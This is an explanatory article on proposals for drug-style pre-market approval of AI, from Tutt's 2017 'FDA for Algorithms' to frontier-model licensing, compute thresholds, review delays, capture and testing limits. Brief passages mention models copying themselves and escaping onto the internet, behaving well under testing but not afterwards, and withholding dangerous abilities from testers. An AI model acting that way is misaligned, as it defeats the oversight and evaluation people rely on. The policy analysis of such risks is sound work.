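# The "FDA for AI" argument: drug-style pre-market approval for algorithms and frontier models

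## How drug approval works, and Andrew Tutt's 2017 case for applying it to algorithms

An "FDA for AI" is a proposed government agency that would keep certain artificial intelligence systems off the market until it had approved them. It is named after the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which decides whether companies may sell new medicines in the United States. Andrew Tutt, then a lawyer at the US Department of Justice, set out the idea at length in 2017. His examples included self-driving cars, stock-trading programs and hiring software. From 2023, other writers extended the idea to frontier models, which are general-purpose AI models among the most capable of their time. Supporters cite drug regulation as proof that a government can make an industry test its products before selling them. Opponents reply that software is unlike medicine, or that the delay would do more harm than good.

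In *An FDA for AI?*, Daniel Carpenter and Carson Ezell (2024) complained that people had mostly used "vague metaphors" to compare AI regulation to the FDA. The FDA's approval procedure is more specific than those metaphors, and some of its details matter a good deal when it is applied to software instead of drugs.

### How a drug reaches the market

A company first tests a candidate drug in the laboratory and on animals. Before giving it to people, the company must file an Investigational New Drug application with the animal data, manufacturing details and a plan for each proposed trial. According to *Step 3* of the FDA's guide for patients, the agency's reviewers then have 30 days to let the trials begin or to impose a "clinical hold", which delays or stops them. Grounds for a hold include unreasonable risk to the volunteers, unqualified investigators and too little information about the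 trial's dangers. Holds are rare, and reviewers more often send comments on the trial's design. This is the first approval gate, a point that a developer may not pass without permission, and it comes years before the company applies to sell the drug.

Trials on people run in three phases. Phase 1 gives the drug to between 20 and 100 people, most of them healthy, over several months to find out how much the body tolerates and what the immediate side effects are. About 70% of drugs go on to Phase 2, which enrols up to several hundred patients with the disease for as long as two years. These trials are still too small to show whether the drug works, but they yield more safety data and help researchers design the larger trials. About a third of Phase 2 drugs go on to Phase 3, which enrols 300 to 3,000 patients for one to four years. Phase 3 tests whether the drug benefits a specific population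 and is the most likely to reveal rare or slow side effects. About 25 to 30% of Phase 3 drugs move on to the next stage. Multiplied together, the agency's figures imply that only six or seven of every hundred drugs entering Phase 1 get through all three phases.

The company then submits its results in a New Drug Application. Every new drug has needed an approved application since 1938, according to the FDA's *New Drug Application (NDA)*. The agency takes up to 60 days to decide whether to accept the application for review. If it does, reviewers judge whether the drug is safe and effective for its proposed use, whether the label is right, and whether the manufacturing methods will keep the drug's quality constant.

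The FDA interprets "safe" in its governing statute to mean that a drug's benefits outweigh its risks. A harsh cancer treatment can therefore count as safe when an equally harsh headache pill would not. The judgement also applies to a stated use. According to the FDA's *Development & Approval Process*, approval means that the benefits outweigh the known and potential risks "for the intended population".

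Post-market monitoring begins once the drug is on sale. The FDA can demand further trials, inspect factories, collect reports of harm to patients, seek changes to the label and withdraw the drug. It can also reverse a withdrawal. The FDA's *Guidance Recap Podcast* describes the case of Tysabri, a multiple sclerosis drug that carries a risk of brain infection. The agency let it back onto the market on condition that patients were evaluated regularly while taking it, along with a new study of the infections.

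### Testing joined to a veto

Carpenter and Ezell define approval regulation as a regime in which a firm must test a product and a regulator uses the results to decide whether the firm may go ahead. The familiar example is pre-market approval, which a product needs before anyone may sell or release it. A regulator exercises the same power at an earlier stage when it imposes a clinical hold.

Governments often require evidence from firms without also requiring permission to release a product. Under a disclosure rule, a firm must hand over information but needs nobody's consent. President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of 2023, for instance, required developers of certain large AI models to report test results to the government, but did not make release depend on those results. An audit requirement brings in an outside examiner, whose findings may embarrass a firm without stopping the release.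 Under liability law, a court orders compensation after the harm has happened, if the victim can prove who caused it.

Carpenter and Ezell argue that testing and the regulator's veto reinforce each other. A regulator usually wants more evidence than a firm would gather on its own, so firms run more tests. They also follow the regulator's methods, because a poorly run trial may lead to rejection. Most of the expense is in the trials, and very little is in the final decision. A drug company also keeps bringing new products to the same agency and earns the most from its newest, so it has reason to protect its reputation with the agency. The AI Now Institute's *Lessons from the FDA for AI* (2024) contrasts this with technology companies, for which a fine often amounts to "a budget line". The incentive may be weaker in software, since Carpenter and Ezell attribute the high profits on new medicines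 partly to patents.

### Why Tutt expected courts to act too late

Tutt's *An FDA for Algorithms* (2017) starts from a change in how programmers work. Deep Blue, the IBM program that beat the chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, evaluated positions using more than 8,000 features, most of which its makers had chosen and weighted by hand. Giraffe, a chess program from 2015, learned to evaluate positions by playing against itself, and after 72 hours of training it did so about as well as programs that experts had refined for decades. Tutt calls programs like Giraffe "trained" and older ones "programmed". The makers of a trained program can be unable to predict what it will do even if they can fully describe its training.

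Tutt distinguishes between predictability, or how hard it is to foresee an algorithm's outputs, and explainability, or how hard it is to account for them afterwards. When IBM's Watson played the quiz show *Jeopardy!* in 2011, it answered "Toronto" in the category "U.S. Cities", and its engineers could only guess why. After a fatal crash involving Tesla's Autopilot, investigators and the company had several possible explanations: the sensors had missed a tractor-trailer, the software had failed to distinguish its white side from a bright sky or had mistaken it for an overpass, or the car had recognised the obstacle but failed to brake. Medicines raise the same two problems. Pfizer was developing Viagra for heart disease when it found that the drug treated erectile dysfunction, and chemists cannot always explain why a drug works.

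Tutt also expects responsibility for an algorithm's harms to be hard to measure, trace and assign. Lawyers have no workable idea of a negligent algorithm as they do of a negligent driver, and a self-driving car might cause one collision to avoid a worse one. If hiring software favours men, the cause might be a programmer's typing error, a flaw in the training data, discrimination in society that the data accurately reflect, or chance. And if one company writes the code, another sells the training data, a customer adapts both and an employee confirms each decision, a court will struggle to divide the blame among them.

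Some of the harms would also be grave, because learned algorithms would help run power grids, assist in surgery and drive cars. Tutt borrows a test from Eric Posner and Glen Weyl, who argued in 2013 for an FDA-like regulator of new financial products. The test is whether a product is opaque, gives slow and uncertain feedback about failure, and could cause severe harm. He concludes that lawsuits and damaged reputations correct most bad products fast enough but would correct bad algorithms too slowly. Tutt also acknowledges a debt to the law professor Ryan Calo, who proposed a Federal Robotics Commission in 2014, but he thinks regulation should target the algorithm rather than the robot around it.

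Tutt's argument is stronger for some of his examples than for others. Counting which applicants get through is enough to detect biased hiring without tracing its cause, and American employment law already applies such a count after the fact. The case for reviewing an algorithm before it is used is strong when a rare failure could kill many people at once, because a remedy after the event is worth much less.

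### What the agency would do

Tutt proposes an agency with three increasingly strict roles. As a standards-setter, it would classify algorithms, write guidance on design and testing, and work out how coders, sellers and users should share liability. As a light regulator, it would require openness. A company might have to let an outside body certify its code in confidence, describe plainly how its product works and where it tends to err, or, under the strictest rules, publish technical details it would prefer to keep as trade secrets. As a hard regulator, the agency would require pre-market approval, but only for certain algorithms in certain uses.

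The agency would need some way to tell which algorithms deserve its attention, and Tutt offers a possible scale of complexity.

| Type | Nickname | Description |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | "White Box" | Entirely deterministic: a fixed set of instructions |
| 1 | "Grey Box" | Not deterministic, but easy to predict and explain |
| 2 | "Black Box" | Difficult or impossible to predict or explain |
| 3 | "Sentient" | Can pass a Turing test, that is, pass for a human in conversation; Tutt equates this with reaching human intelligence |
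| 4 | "Singularity" | Can improve itself recursively, each version building a better one |

Most software would fall at the bottom of the scale and escape federal scrutiny. The scale is inconsistent, however, because its first three types describe how well people understand an algorithm and its last two describe how capable it is. It also leaves out danger. A film recommender and a surgical assistant may both be black boxes, but Tutt himself says the recommender is no cause for concern. An agency would also have to measure the consequences of failure before it could use the scale to decide where to require approval.

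His sample performance standards come closer to that. A self-driving car would have to show, with 95% statistical confidence, that it would be involved in fewer than 1.13 fatal accidents per 100 million vehicle miles, with fewer than 80 injuries over the same distance. Both figures come from 2012 US traffic data. Proving such low rates would take an enormous amount of driving, but the standard is clear. Hiring software would have to show, with the same confidence, that its favoured candidates did not underrepresent any legally protected group by more than 20%, a margin Tutt takes from federal guidelines on employee selection. The third sample, for stock-trading algorithms, only requires the maker to predict how much returns will swing and tell investors, which is closer to disclosure than to a safety threshold. Tutt found firm numbers where there was already a countable harm and a benchmark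 for it, but he proposes none for an algorithm without a settled use.

The agency could attach conditions to its approval. It might clear a cruise-control algorithm for highways only, and using it in a town would then be "off-label," the medical term for using an approved product in a way its approval does not cover. Tutt would allow legal sanctions for off-label use of an algorithm as well as for marketing an unapproved one. That is stricter than medical practice, where doctors may generally prescribe an approved drug for an unapproved purpose and the law mainly restricts what the manufacturer promotes. Tutt's approach also requires the agency to be able to list a product's intended uses in advance.

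### A history of disasters

Tutt uses the FDA's history to answer readers who doubt that the country needs such an agency. The Food and Drug Act of 1906 followed a scandal over adulterated food and medicines. It set rules for purity and labelling, but anyone could still sell almost any non-narcotic drug without testing it.

In 1937 a Tennessee manufacturer mixed sulfanilamide, an effective but foul-tasting antibacterial, with diethylene glycol to make it easier for children to swallow. Diethylene glycol is a sweet liquid commonly used as antifreeze, and the company did not check whether the mixture was toxic. As deaths mounted, it tried to recall the medicine without telling anyone it was poisonous. More than a hundred people died, many of them children, before the FDA tracked down the remaining stock. The next year Congress passed the Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, which gave the agency the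 power to review drugs before sale.

The 1938 Act did not specify how a company had to prove a drug was safe. It also let doctors give unapproved drugs to any number of patients, as long as they called it an experiment. So when an American company applied in 1960 to sell thalidomide, a sedative already in use abroad, it had distributed tens of thousands of doses without any controlled trial. FDA staff held up the application for about a year because the company's claims did not match the results of even cursory animal tests. During that year, doctors elsewhere linked the drug to severe birth defects. Thousands of children worldwide were born with disabilities, but only a handful in the United States. Congress responded with the 1962 amendments, which required controlled trials of both safety and efficacy, and protections for the people in them.

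Tutt sees this as a stable pattern in which crises lead to new powers, and he advises Congress to create an agency for algorithms before a crisis comes. The history supports this advice less than he suggests. Each power in his account followed a disaster, so he has no example of legislators acting before one. Congress also learned from the disasters what to require. After 1937 it was plain that someone should test medicines for toxicity, and thalidomide showed that the law required proof without defining it. An agency founded before any comparable accident with algorithms would have to guess which tests matter.

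Thalidomide does support the narrower claim that a veto can protect people from a danger nobody has yet identified, provided that the regulator can recognise weak evidence. The United States already required approval before sale in 1960, and this spared most American families from a drug that did great damage in countries where it was on sale. The reviewers refused to be hurried because the evidence was thin, although they did not foresee birth defects.

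### Objections, and a reply from 2020

Tutt answers the objection that regulation would come too soon by arguing that algorithms improve so quickly that "too soon" could become "too late" almost immediately. That is a fair reason to start building expertise early, but a weaker reason to start vetoing products, because the same speed would make an early agency's tests go out of date.

Tutt takes seriously the case for leaving regulation to the states, whose courts adapted accident law to the motor car. But he objects that algorithms cross state lines with the cars or websites that contain them, that judges without technical training would adapt old principles slowly, and that companies would face fifty sets of rules. He also objects to dividing the work among existing federal agencies, because different regulators could treat the same algorithm differently in a car and in a drone, without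 learning from each other. Here he draws on Oren Bar-Gill and Elizabeth Warren, who had argued that consumer credit was badly regulated because the only agency motivated to regulate it well lacked the authority that others had.

Tutt wavers on how far to centralise regulation. In one passage he says a new agency would be worth having even if other agencies kept primary control of their own technologies, but in another he wants it to have "ultimate authority" over every algorithm, whatever the product. In a single sentence on the risks, he admits that concentrating so much power could lead to regulatory capture, where a regulator's decisions come to favour the firms it regulates, but thinks the alternative is "likelier to be incoherence and inaction".

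Tutt also wanted the agency to be politically independent. He admired the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, whose single director the President could dismiss only for cause, but an appeals court had ruled against that design in 2016, so he proposed a multi-member commission like the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) as a fallback. The Supreme Court struck down the director's protection in 2020. On June 29, 2026, in *Trump v. Slaughter*, it held that the President may also dismiss FTC commissioners at will, overruling the 1935 precedent on which such commissions had relied. The President can now probably dismiss members of dozens of similar agencies at will, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026), although the Court upheld the protection of Federal Reserve governors the same day. Congress could therefore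 no longer give an AI regulator the protection from dismissal that Tutt had in mind, but drug-style approval does not depend on it, since the FDA itself is part of a cabinet department and the President can dismiss its commissioner.

In an early scholarly reply, *Administering Artificial Intelligence* (2020), Alicia Solow-Niederman argued that an "FDA for algorithms" would be "of limited utility" because AI is fast, complex and unpredictable, and because private firms hold most of the money and expertise. She preferred to govern the data that go into algorithms, where the public could still have a say in what companies build. In a 2020 interview for the UCLA Institute for Technology, Law and Policy's podcast, she called the comparison with drugs "very tempting" but said that a drug takes years to develop and its composition stays fixed once patients are using it, while a company may change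 an algorithm every few weeks. Companies often should make such changes, because an algorithm that learned from old data makes worse predictions as conditions change. Clearing each revision would be impractical, and she thought the conflict "irreconcilable".

She was speaking of approval as a general solution for all algorithms, whereas Tutt wanted to regulate only a few. Her point about revisions still applies to those few. A self-driving car that met the 1.13 standard in testing might receive new software the following month, and Tutt has no rule for when the changed version needs a new approval.

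## 2023 to 2024: calls to license frontier models, and the objections of cost and capture

Andrew Tutt wanted to require approval for certain algorithms in certain uses, such as a car's software on public roads. After OpenAI released its chatbot ChatGPT in November 2022, most new proposals would have required a license for any model that was unusually capable or built with an unusual amount of computing power, however customers meant to use it.

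At a Senate hearing on May 16, 2023, Christina Montgomery of IBM asked Congress to regulate specific uses of AI rather than the technology itself (Hendrix, *Transcript*, 2023). Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, suggested licensing and testing requirements for developing and releasing models "above a threshold of capabilities". In remarks that PBS broadcast, he proposed a new agency that could grant and revoke licences. Under his proposal, models would have to pass tests for dangerous capabilities, such as copying themselves and escaping onto the internet, and independent auditors would check that they met the standards.

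Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor at New York University, asked for a safety review like the FDA's "prior to widespread deployment", according to Fox News' *Altman discusses his 'greatest fears' for AI at Senate hearing*. He also wanted an agency that could recall flawed systems. In testimony that TIME printed, he proposed that independent scientists examine a model before its release in something like a clinical trial. Marcus (2023), in *Replies to Senate Queries*, added that the companies should pay for the inspections. His review would apply only before wide release, whereas Altman's licence could also cover a model's development.

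At least four senators, including the Republican Lindsey Graham, supported a federal AI agency at the hearing, according to the law firm Pillsbury. One of the four, Richard Durbin, also doubted that Congress could respond quickly and with enough expertise. Understanding AI's *Congress shouldn't rush into regulating AI* said Altman's plan "isn't ready for prime time".

That July, *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023), by Markus Anderljung and colleagues, defined a frontier model as one whose capabilities could be dangerous enough to threaten public safety. The paper proposed safety standards, along with registration and reporting so that officials could see what companies were building. Licensing was one way to enforce the standards. In a passage that the AI Now Institute quotes, the paper described a licence to deploy a frontier model widely, "and potentially to develop it as well", and compared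 it with the permissions that airlines, power stations, drug makers and banks already need.

Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley published a bipartisan framework in September 2023. It would license developers of advanced general-purpose models such as GPT-4 and of models for high-risk uses such as facial recognition, so it covered the kind of algorithm Tutt had wanted to regulate as well as frontier models. The licence conditions concerned the company's conduct, requiring it to maintain programmes for risk management, testing before deployment, data governance and incident reporting. The framework did not say what test result would keep a model off the market, so it proposed licensing without clearly proposing approval regulation.

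### A schematic with two gates

The most detailed plan of the period, *Certified Safe* (2024), is modeled more on the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which certifies new aircraft designs, than on the FDA. It describes a Federal AI Administration with authority over any model whose training would take more than 10²⁶ floating-point operations (individual arithmetic steps). No known model had exceeded that threshold when the plan appeared. A developer would report how much computing it intended to use and, above the threshold, would need permission before training and again before deployment.

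To pass the training gate, the developer files an application with five parts:

- the model's design, its training data and the planned form of deployment
- a training timetable, including the number of operations
- predictions of how the model will score on tests at points during training
- safety measures for the training run
- the data centres involved, with evidence that they can resist theft

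A board of agency officials and independent experts examines the predictions especially closely because they determine how much safety and security the developer must provide. The main argument for requiring approval this early is that a trained model could be stolen. The model is essentially a single computer file, and a foreign government that copied it would have the model without paying to train it. Carpenter and Ezell note that failed drugs on a company's shelf pose little danger of this kind.

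During training, which takes months, the developer saves copies of the unfinished model and tests them. If the scores fall outside the predicted range, the developer must revise its forecast and may have to tighten security. The board can halt the run, for instance if the model matches the best in the world only a third of the way through training and is still improving fast. Meanwhile the agency draws up a list of requirements for deployment, and the developer plans experiments to show that the model meets each one.

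At the deployment gate, the developer runs those experiments, including attempts to draw out the model's worst behaviour, and uses the results to argue that the model meets every requirement. The agency has full access to the model and repeats a sample of the experiments, preferably without telling the developer which ones. If the model fails a requirement, the developer can alter it and repeat many of the tests, or ask to deploy it more narrowly. Approval comes with a card listing the permitted forms of deployment, and any other deployment is illegal.

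After release, the agency inspects the developer, collects incident reports and can suspend or revoke its approval. The developer may retrain a released model to fix a safety problem without taking it offline if it notifies the agency. This partly answers Solow-Niederman's objection about frequent revisions.

*Certified Safe* does not list the requirements AI would have to meet under its plan. Aviation rules are exact. For example, a twin-engine airliner that has climbed 400 feet after take-off must still be able to climb at a gradient of at least 1.2%. *Certified Safe* describes the difficulty of writing equivalent rules for AI as perhaps the greatest threat to the whole idea.

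### Approval as a source of evidence

Pre-market approval may be useful even if the agency rarely refuses anyone. The AI Now Institute takes this argument from the legal scholar Amy Kapczynski, who has written that people knew little about how drugs worked until an agency gave companies a reason to find out. Over time, the FDA's demands built expertise that doctors and outside researchers could also use. AI developers know far more about their models than anyone else, and they have commercial reasons not to share what they know. AI Now would ask them to prove benefit as well as safety, because a regulator cannot weigh risks against unmeasured benefits.

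The FDA's record gives the argument some support. Companies often promise to carry out further studies once a drug is on sale. Carpenter and Ezell cite a count of 85 such promises for drugs approved in 2008, of which companies had fulfilled 26 (31%) five years later. Some of the studies may have needed longer than five years. Still, a company already selling its product has much less reason to hurry than one that must finish its trials first, and the same would be true of an AI developer that owed the government test results after release.

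The AI Now Institute stops short of endorsing a new agency. In a shorter text on the same question, it warns that "check-box certification" could distract officials from using the powers they already have.

### The cost of testing and the cost of waiting

Out of Control's *An FDA for AI Would Make America Less Safe*, an essay from 2026, opens with the heart drug propranolol. The FDA first approved it in 1968, three years after it became available in Europe, and the essay cites estimates that delays to this and related drugs caused thousands of deaths a year. It attributes the delays to officials' incentives, since they face criticism when an approved drug hurts someone but nobody holds them responsible for the "invisible graveyard" of patients who died waiting. The same caution protected American families from thalidomide, so neither example is enough to determine how cautious a regulator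 should be.

A typical drug takes 10 to 15 years from discovery to approval, according to a US National Academies figure that the essay quotes, and clinical trials can take up to a decade of that. Cost estimates depend on what they include. Thomas Moore and colleagues (2018) put the median cost of a pivotal trial, the kind that supports an approval, at $19 million for new drugs approved in 2015 and 2016. Joseph DiMasi and colleagues (2016) estimated about $2.6 billion per approved drug, including laboratory work, failed drugs and the return investors could have earned elsewhere.

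The agency's review is short by comparison. Reviewers have six to ten months to decide, and *Certified Safe* cites a median review time of 11 months in 2022, down from 32.5 months in 1980, even though the FDA was approving more drugs. Faster review would therefore save a drug company only a few months out of a decade, which fits Carpenter and Ezell's point that the trials are the main cost.

Economists have long argued over whether stricter rules also kept good drugs off the market. Sam Peltzman (1973) found that companies introduced about 40 new drugs a year before the 1962 amendments and about 16 a year afterwards, and he saw no sign that the missing drugs were mostly useless. But the number had started to fall before 1962, and when the FDA reviewed some 3,400 products it had cleared between 1938 and 1962 without proof that they worked, it eventually judged more than 1,000 ineffective.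 The amendments probably deterred some useful drugs and removed many useless ones. Most of the frontier proposals cover only safety, so they would avoid part of this deterrent effect, though AI Now's demand for proof of benefit would bring it back.

Testing is a bigger burden than review for drugs, but the reverse may be true for AI. A clinical trial has to wait for patients to get better or worse, whereas a developer can run most tests on a model much faster once it has built the tests. A company that spends more than $100 million on training can also afford testing more easily. Out of Control compares the 10 to 15 years a drug takes to reach the market with AI models that "often come and go in just 10-15 months", but discovery and trials take up most of the drug's time. The FDA's review time is the better comparison, and it is still long enough to be a serious problem.

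OpenAI previewed GPT-5.6 on June 26, 2026, and had GPT-6.2 Astra on the market by mid-November, a little under five months later. If OpenAI had applied for approval on the day of the preview, with its tests complete, and the agency had taken ten months, the FDA's standard time, GPT-5.6 would have reached customers in late April 2027. Even a six-month review would have ended in late December 2026, weeks after GPT-6.2 Astra went on sale. If the agency could review several models at once, new models would come out as often as before, but each would be ten months old at release. If it reviewed them one at a time, the gap between releases would also double to about ten months.

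An AI agency could set its own timetable rather than copy the FDA's. Under *Certified Safe*, it would start checking results while the developer was still running tests. Developers have also chosen to accept long delays. Altman told the senators that OpenAI had tested GPT-4 for more than six months before releasing it, longer than the whole interval between GPT-5.6 and GPT-6.2 Astra. But competition has shortened the time between releases, and a review that adds even three months would now take up more than half of it.

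### Capture, and advantages without it

Delay and paperwork burden some firms more than others, and critics of licensing often call this regulatory capture. They usually make one of three claims, each of which needs its own evidence.

One objection is that incumbents lobby for rules their rivals cannot afford. Adam Thierer and Neil Chilson argued this within weeks of the Senate hearing, in R Street's *The Problem with AI Licensing & an "FDA for Algorithms"* (2023). They remarked on how "chummy" Altman was with the senators, and on Durbin's delight that AI firms were in effect telling him, "Stop me before I innovate again!" They argued that companies that help write the first rules can gain by raising their competitors' costs. Microsoft lobbied for licensing too, so the suspicion is reasonable. But this shows only a motive, and big companies did not all want the same thing. At the same hearing,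 IBM opposed regulating the technology itself.

Critics also claim that regulators come to depend on the firms they regulate, and the FDA's history supplies more evidence for this. Fees from applicants pay for 65% of the agency's work, according to a 2022 estimate cited by the AI Now Institute. The FDA negotiates these fees with industry every five years and reports to applicants on whether it met its deadlines. Scott Gottlieb joined the board of the drug company Pfizer within four months of announcing his resignation as FDA commissioner.

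An AI agency would probably need to rent computing power from Amazon, Microsoft or Google to run its tests, and those companies sell AI products that it would oversee. It would also struggle to hire, since only about 5% of Americans with doctorates in AI work in government. *Certified Safe* suggests easing the shortage by having trusted developers supply automated tests, but the agency would then rely on the firms for its methods as well as its money. Reducing delays can increase this dependence. The FDA's review times fell sharply after a 1992 law allowed it to charge drug companies fees and use them to hire more reviewers.

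The third claim is that large firms do better even under a regulator that nobody has captured. Daniel Carpenter modelled this mathematically in *Protection without Capture* (2004). In it, the regulator learns more about a product the longer it waits and is wary of approving a bad one, but people who want the product press it to hurry. That pressure weakens once patients have an alternative, so early applicants win approval faster. Firms that apply often also benefit, because the regulator knows them better. *Certified Safe* predicts the same in AI, with shorter reviews and a lighter burden of proof for the most prolific developers. Quick approvals for big companies are therefore weak evidence of capture, and rules against conflicts of interest would not remove the advantage.

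### Small firms and open weights

Supporters of licensing reply that most small firms would never have to deal with the regulator, because only a few rich companies can afford a training run of 10²⁶ operations. The government could also subsidise the occasional newcomer. That was a good answer in 2024, but a fixed threshold soon becomes outdated. *Certified Safe* cites estimates that the computing needed for a given level of performance halves about every eight months, while a dollar buys twice as much computing every two years. At those rates, the computing needed would fall by a factor of 64 over four years and its price by a factor of four, so a model that cost $150 million to train would cost about $600,000. That is close to the $1 million that Paul Scharre of the Center for a New American Security projected for 2028.

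If an agency kept its compute threshold fixed, it would miss new models as capable as those it used to review, because developers could train them with far less computing power. Lowering the threshold would catch these models but also bring in the small firms the agency had promised to spare. *Certified Safe* suggests several tiers, from simple reporting to full certification, but concedes that nobody yet knows how to reliably tell dangerous models from harmless ones.

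The reply is harder to defend for open-weight models. Their developers publish the trained parameters, or weights, so that a start-up or a university can download and adapt a model it could not afford to train. The start-up would stay under the threshold and file nothing. But the original developer would need approval to publish a model above the threshold, and the conditions in *Certified Safe* would be hard to meet. The tests would have to cover what strangers might do by retraining the model, and after publication nobody could inspect or recall every copy. Carpenter and Ezell add that the firms deploying such models often lack the expertise to test them rigorously.

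A cautious agency might refuse many open-weight releases, and small firms that never applied for a license would then lose models they rely on. Thierer and Chilson warned in 2023 that a new agency would probably constrain open source. The size threshold does not resolve this concern, because it protects a small firm that trains its own modest model much better than one that builds on another company's large model. However, a developer cannot take back weights that turn out to be dangerous, so the case for review before release is stronger for open weights than for a model that stays on the company's own servers.

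Published weights also raise a free speech question. Out of Control argues that drug-style approval for tools that generate speech resembles a prior restraint, a government ban on speech before it occurs, which US courts seldom allow. The AI Now Institute suggests that a rule against selling an unapproved product might raise fewer constitutional problems than one against marketing it, but a sales rule would not cover weights that a developer gives away.

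## 2024 to 2025: whether a general-purpose model can pass a drug-style test, and whether requiring one is a pause

Even a well-funded agency free of regulatory capture would need a way to tell whether a model was safe enough to approve. Carpenter and Ezell set out the conditions that let the FDA do this for drugs and found that frontier AI largely does not meet them yet. If they are right, a law requiring approval could keep every new frontier model off the market, which some supporters of an FDA for AI want.

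### What the agency would have to see

Drug regulators have an obvious thing to regulate, the molecule. The law helps define it by giving each drug under study its own legal status, and the molecule sold in the pharmacy is the same one tested in the trial. Because reports from thousands of patients all concern the same molecule, the FDA can combine them.

A frontier model is harder to define as a single product. Customers fine-tune it, or train it further on their own data, and build it into agents, which are programs that let a model use tools and carry out long tasks. Either change can add abilities or weaken safeguards that the original tests covered. Carpenter and Ezell point out that this makes it unclear when a modified model counts as a new product, and whether an accident with one version is evidence about the others. An agency could approve a model only for use with particular software,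 but it would then have to review an application for every combination of model and software.

The companies are easier to identify because few of them build frontier models. Carpenter and Ezell suggest that approval regulation may depend on an industry having a small number of large firms. That is a problem for anyone who hopes to regulate AI without entrenching incumbents, because the concentration that critics object to would also make the agency's job manageable. However, the company that develops a model is often not the one that deploys it. Doctors decide who takes an approved drug, and professional rules and lawsuits discipline them, but AI has no comparable profession.

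Drug trials are difficult to run in secret because the company has registered the drug with the FDA, hospitals and funding agencies know about the trial, and outside statisticians help design it. Even so, many important trials go unreported. Supervision is closer in banking, where American agencies employed more than 60,000 examiners in 2022 and regulators track hundreds of measures of each institution every quarter. AI developers disclose far less, and some may not fully document their tests even internally. An AI company could show the approving agency only its favourable results, or change the model after the agency had examined it.

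Unapproved drugs also have trouble reaching patients, partly because insurers pay only for listed products from recognised providers. An AI company, however, can profit from a model without outside customers by using it in its own research. *Certified Safe* lists internal use among the kinds of deployment that an agency would struggle to detect. Training is easier to detect, at least while it takes enough computing power for data-centre operators to notice.

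National regulators also can't enforce their rules abroad. A dangerous drug on sale abroad mostly harms patients there, but people can use a model trained abroad to attack targets anywhere. Carpenter and Ezell therefore think common international rules would matter far more for AI than they do for medicine. They do not assume that countries would compete to have the weakest rules, because European drug regulators used to ask for less evidence than the FDA but moved towards the American standard over time.

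### Three million clean trials

Carpenter and Ezell say the two greatest obstacles are enforcement and, "perhaps most important", the lack of well-established measures of catastrophic risk from AI. Drug reviewers usually know which harms to look for. Many medicines strain the liver, for example, and toxicologists have long been able to measure the damage and, with enough patients, estimate how often it leads to a transplant or death.

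If the true failure rate is *p*, the chance of getting through *n* independent trials without a failure is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting that chance to 5% and solving for *p* gives about 3/*n* when *n* is large. So after *n* trials without a failure, a tester can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below roughly 3/*n*.

| Clean record | Upper bound on the failure rate |
|---|---|
| 300 patients (a small Phase 3 trial) | 1 in 100 |
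| 3,000 patients (a large one) | 1 in 1,000 |
| 3 million trials of a model | 1 in 1 million |
| 265 million miles of driving | 1.13 per 100 million miles |

The last row is Tutt's standard for fatal accidents involving self-driving cars. A thousand test cars each driving 50,000 miles a year would need more than five years to meet it, and one fatal accident during testing would raise the requirement to about 420 million miles.

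Drug trials do not rule out rare dangers either. A trial of 3,000 people could easily miss a side effect that affects one patient in 5,000, and the FDA relies on post-market monitoring to catch it. This is reasonable for drugs because the harm usually arrives one patient at a time, and the agency can withdraw the product before many more people are hurt. Monitoring after release is poorly suited to a harm that might be enormous the first time it happened.

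A computer can run three million trials of a model without waiting for anyone to recover, but the formula holds only if the trials are independent and resemble real use. A million variations on one request are closer to one trial than to a million. Even at the bound of one failure per million, a service that answered a billion requests a day would fail a thousand times a day.

The formula is even less useful when attackers are involved, because they do not choose their requests at random. They search for one that defeats the safeguards, and can then reuse and share it. Results from millions of ordinary requests reveal little about how long that search would take.

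Testers also cannot count a failure that nobody has thought to look for. Carpenter and Ezell compare red teaming, in which testers try to provoke a model into harmful behaviour, with the stress tests that financial regulators run on banks. Regulators ran such tests before the 2008 crisis but did not include a severe enough fall in house prices. Tests of a new and more capable model could similarly miss an ability that no earlier model had.

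A model might also behave well when tested and not afterwards. Carpenter and Ezell raised the concern in 2024 that training might encourage this in advanced models. A good score can also mislead because the test questions may have been in the model's training data. Developers had largely not standardised their tests, so an agency could not easily have compared results between companies. *Certified Safe* lists unreliable tests among the main challenges to its own plan.

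Testing is therefore better at showing danger than at ruling it out. If a model produces working instructions for a weapon, the agency has a good reason to refuse approval. But a failure to produce them could mean that the model lacks the ability, that the testers prompted it poorly, or that it withheld the instructions.

Carpenter and Ezell do not think these obstacles are permanent. The FDA's present methods grew out of decades of work in pharmacology, statistics and cancer research. In some fields the agency now approves most new drugs on stand-in measures, such as tumour growth, which researchers can observe sooner than survival. Carpenter and Ezell expect AI regulators to learn in a similar way from reporting rules and early testing. An AI agency would probably need stand-ins too, but medical researchers can check theirs against records of patients who died, and there are no AI catastrophes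 to check against. Carpenter and Ezell concede that a gradual approach has a serious flaw, since the worst accidents might be irreversible.

### The argument that approval means a pause

If nobody can yet measure the risk, an approval law seems to have a simple consequence:

1. No developer may release a model until it has shown the model to be safe.
2. Nobody can yet show that the most capable models are safe.
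3. So no developer may release the most capable models.

Max Tegmark, a physicist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and president of the Future of Life Institute, welcomes the conclusion. In March 2023 the institute published an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training models more powerful than GPT-4. That September, in Albergotti's *Author of ‘pause AI’ letter reflects on its impact* (2023), he called for an FDA for AI and predicted that safety standards "will cause there to be a pause", because companies would have to wait until they could demonstrate safety.

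His *Written Statement of Dr. Max Tegmark to the AI Insight Forum* (2023), submitted to a group of senators a month later, sets two standards. For highly capable general-purpose systems, an audit would have to find that the expected benefits outweighed the risks. For "uncontrollable AI", the government would grant no licence until it could be "absolutely certain" that the safeguards were sufficient. Tegmark defines uncontrollable AI as systems so far beyond human ability that people cannot effectively control them. No system that fits this definition could pass a test of control, so his licensing requirement amounts to a ban on this category.

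People who worry about AI disagreed over how far the two policies differ. Also in September 2023, Ben West of the Center for Effective Altruism, a nonprofit, hosted an online debate about pausing AI. David Manheim (2023), in *What's in a Pause?*, urged every country to ban the training or deployment of any model larger than GPT-4 that an international regulator had not reviewed. The regulator could reject applications. *Pause For Thought*, a summary of the debate on the blog Astral Codex Ten, likened Manheim's regulator to the FDA and classed his plan as a "regulatory pause". Matthew Barnett, another participant, opposed most kinds of pause, partly because temporary bans tend to last, but was willing to consider licensing.

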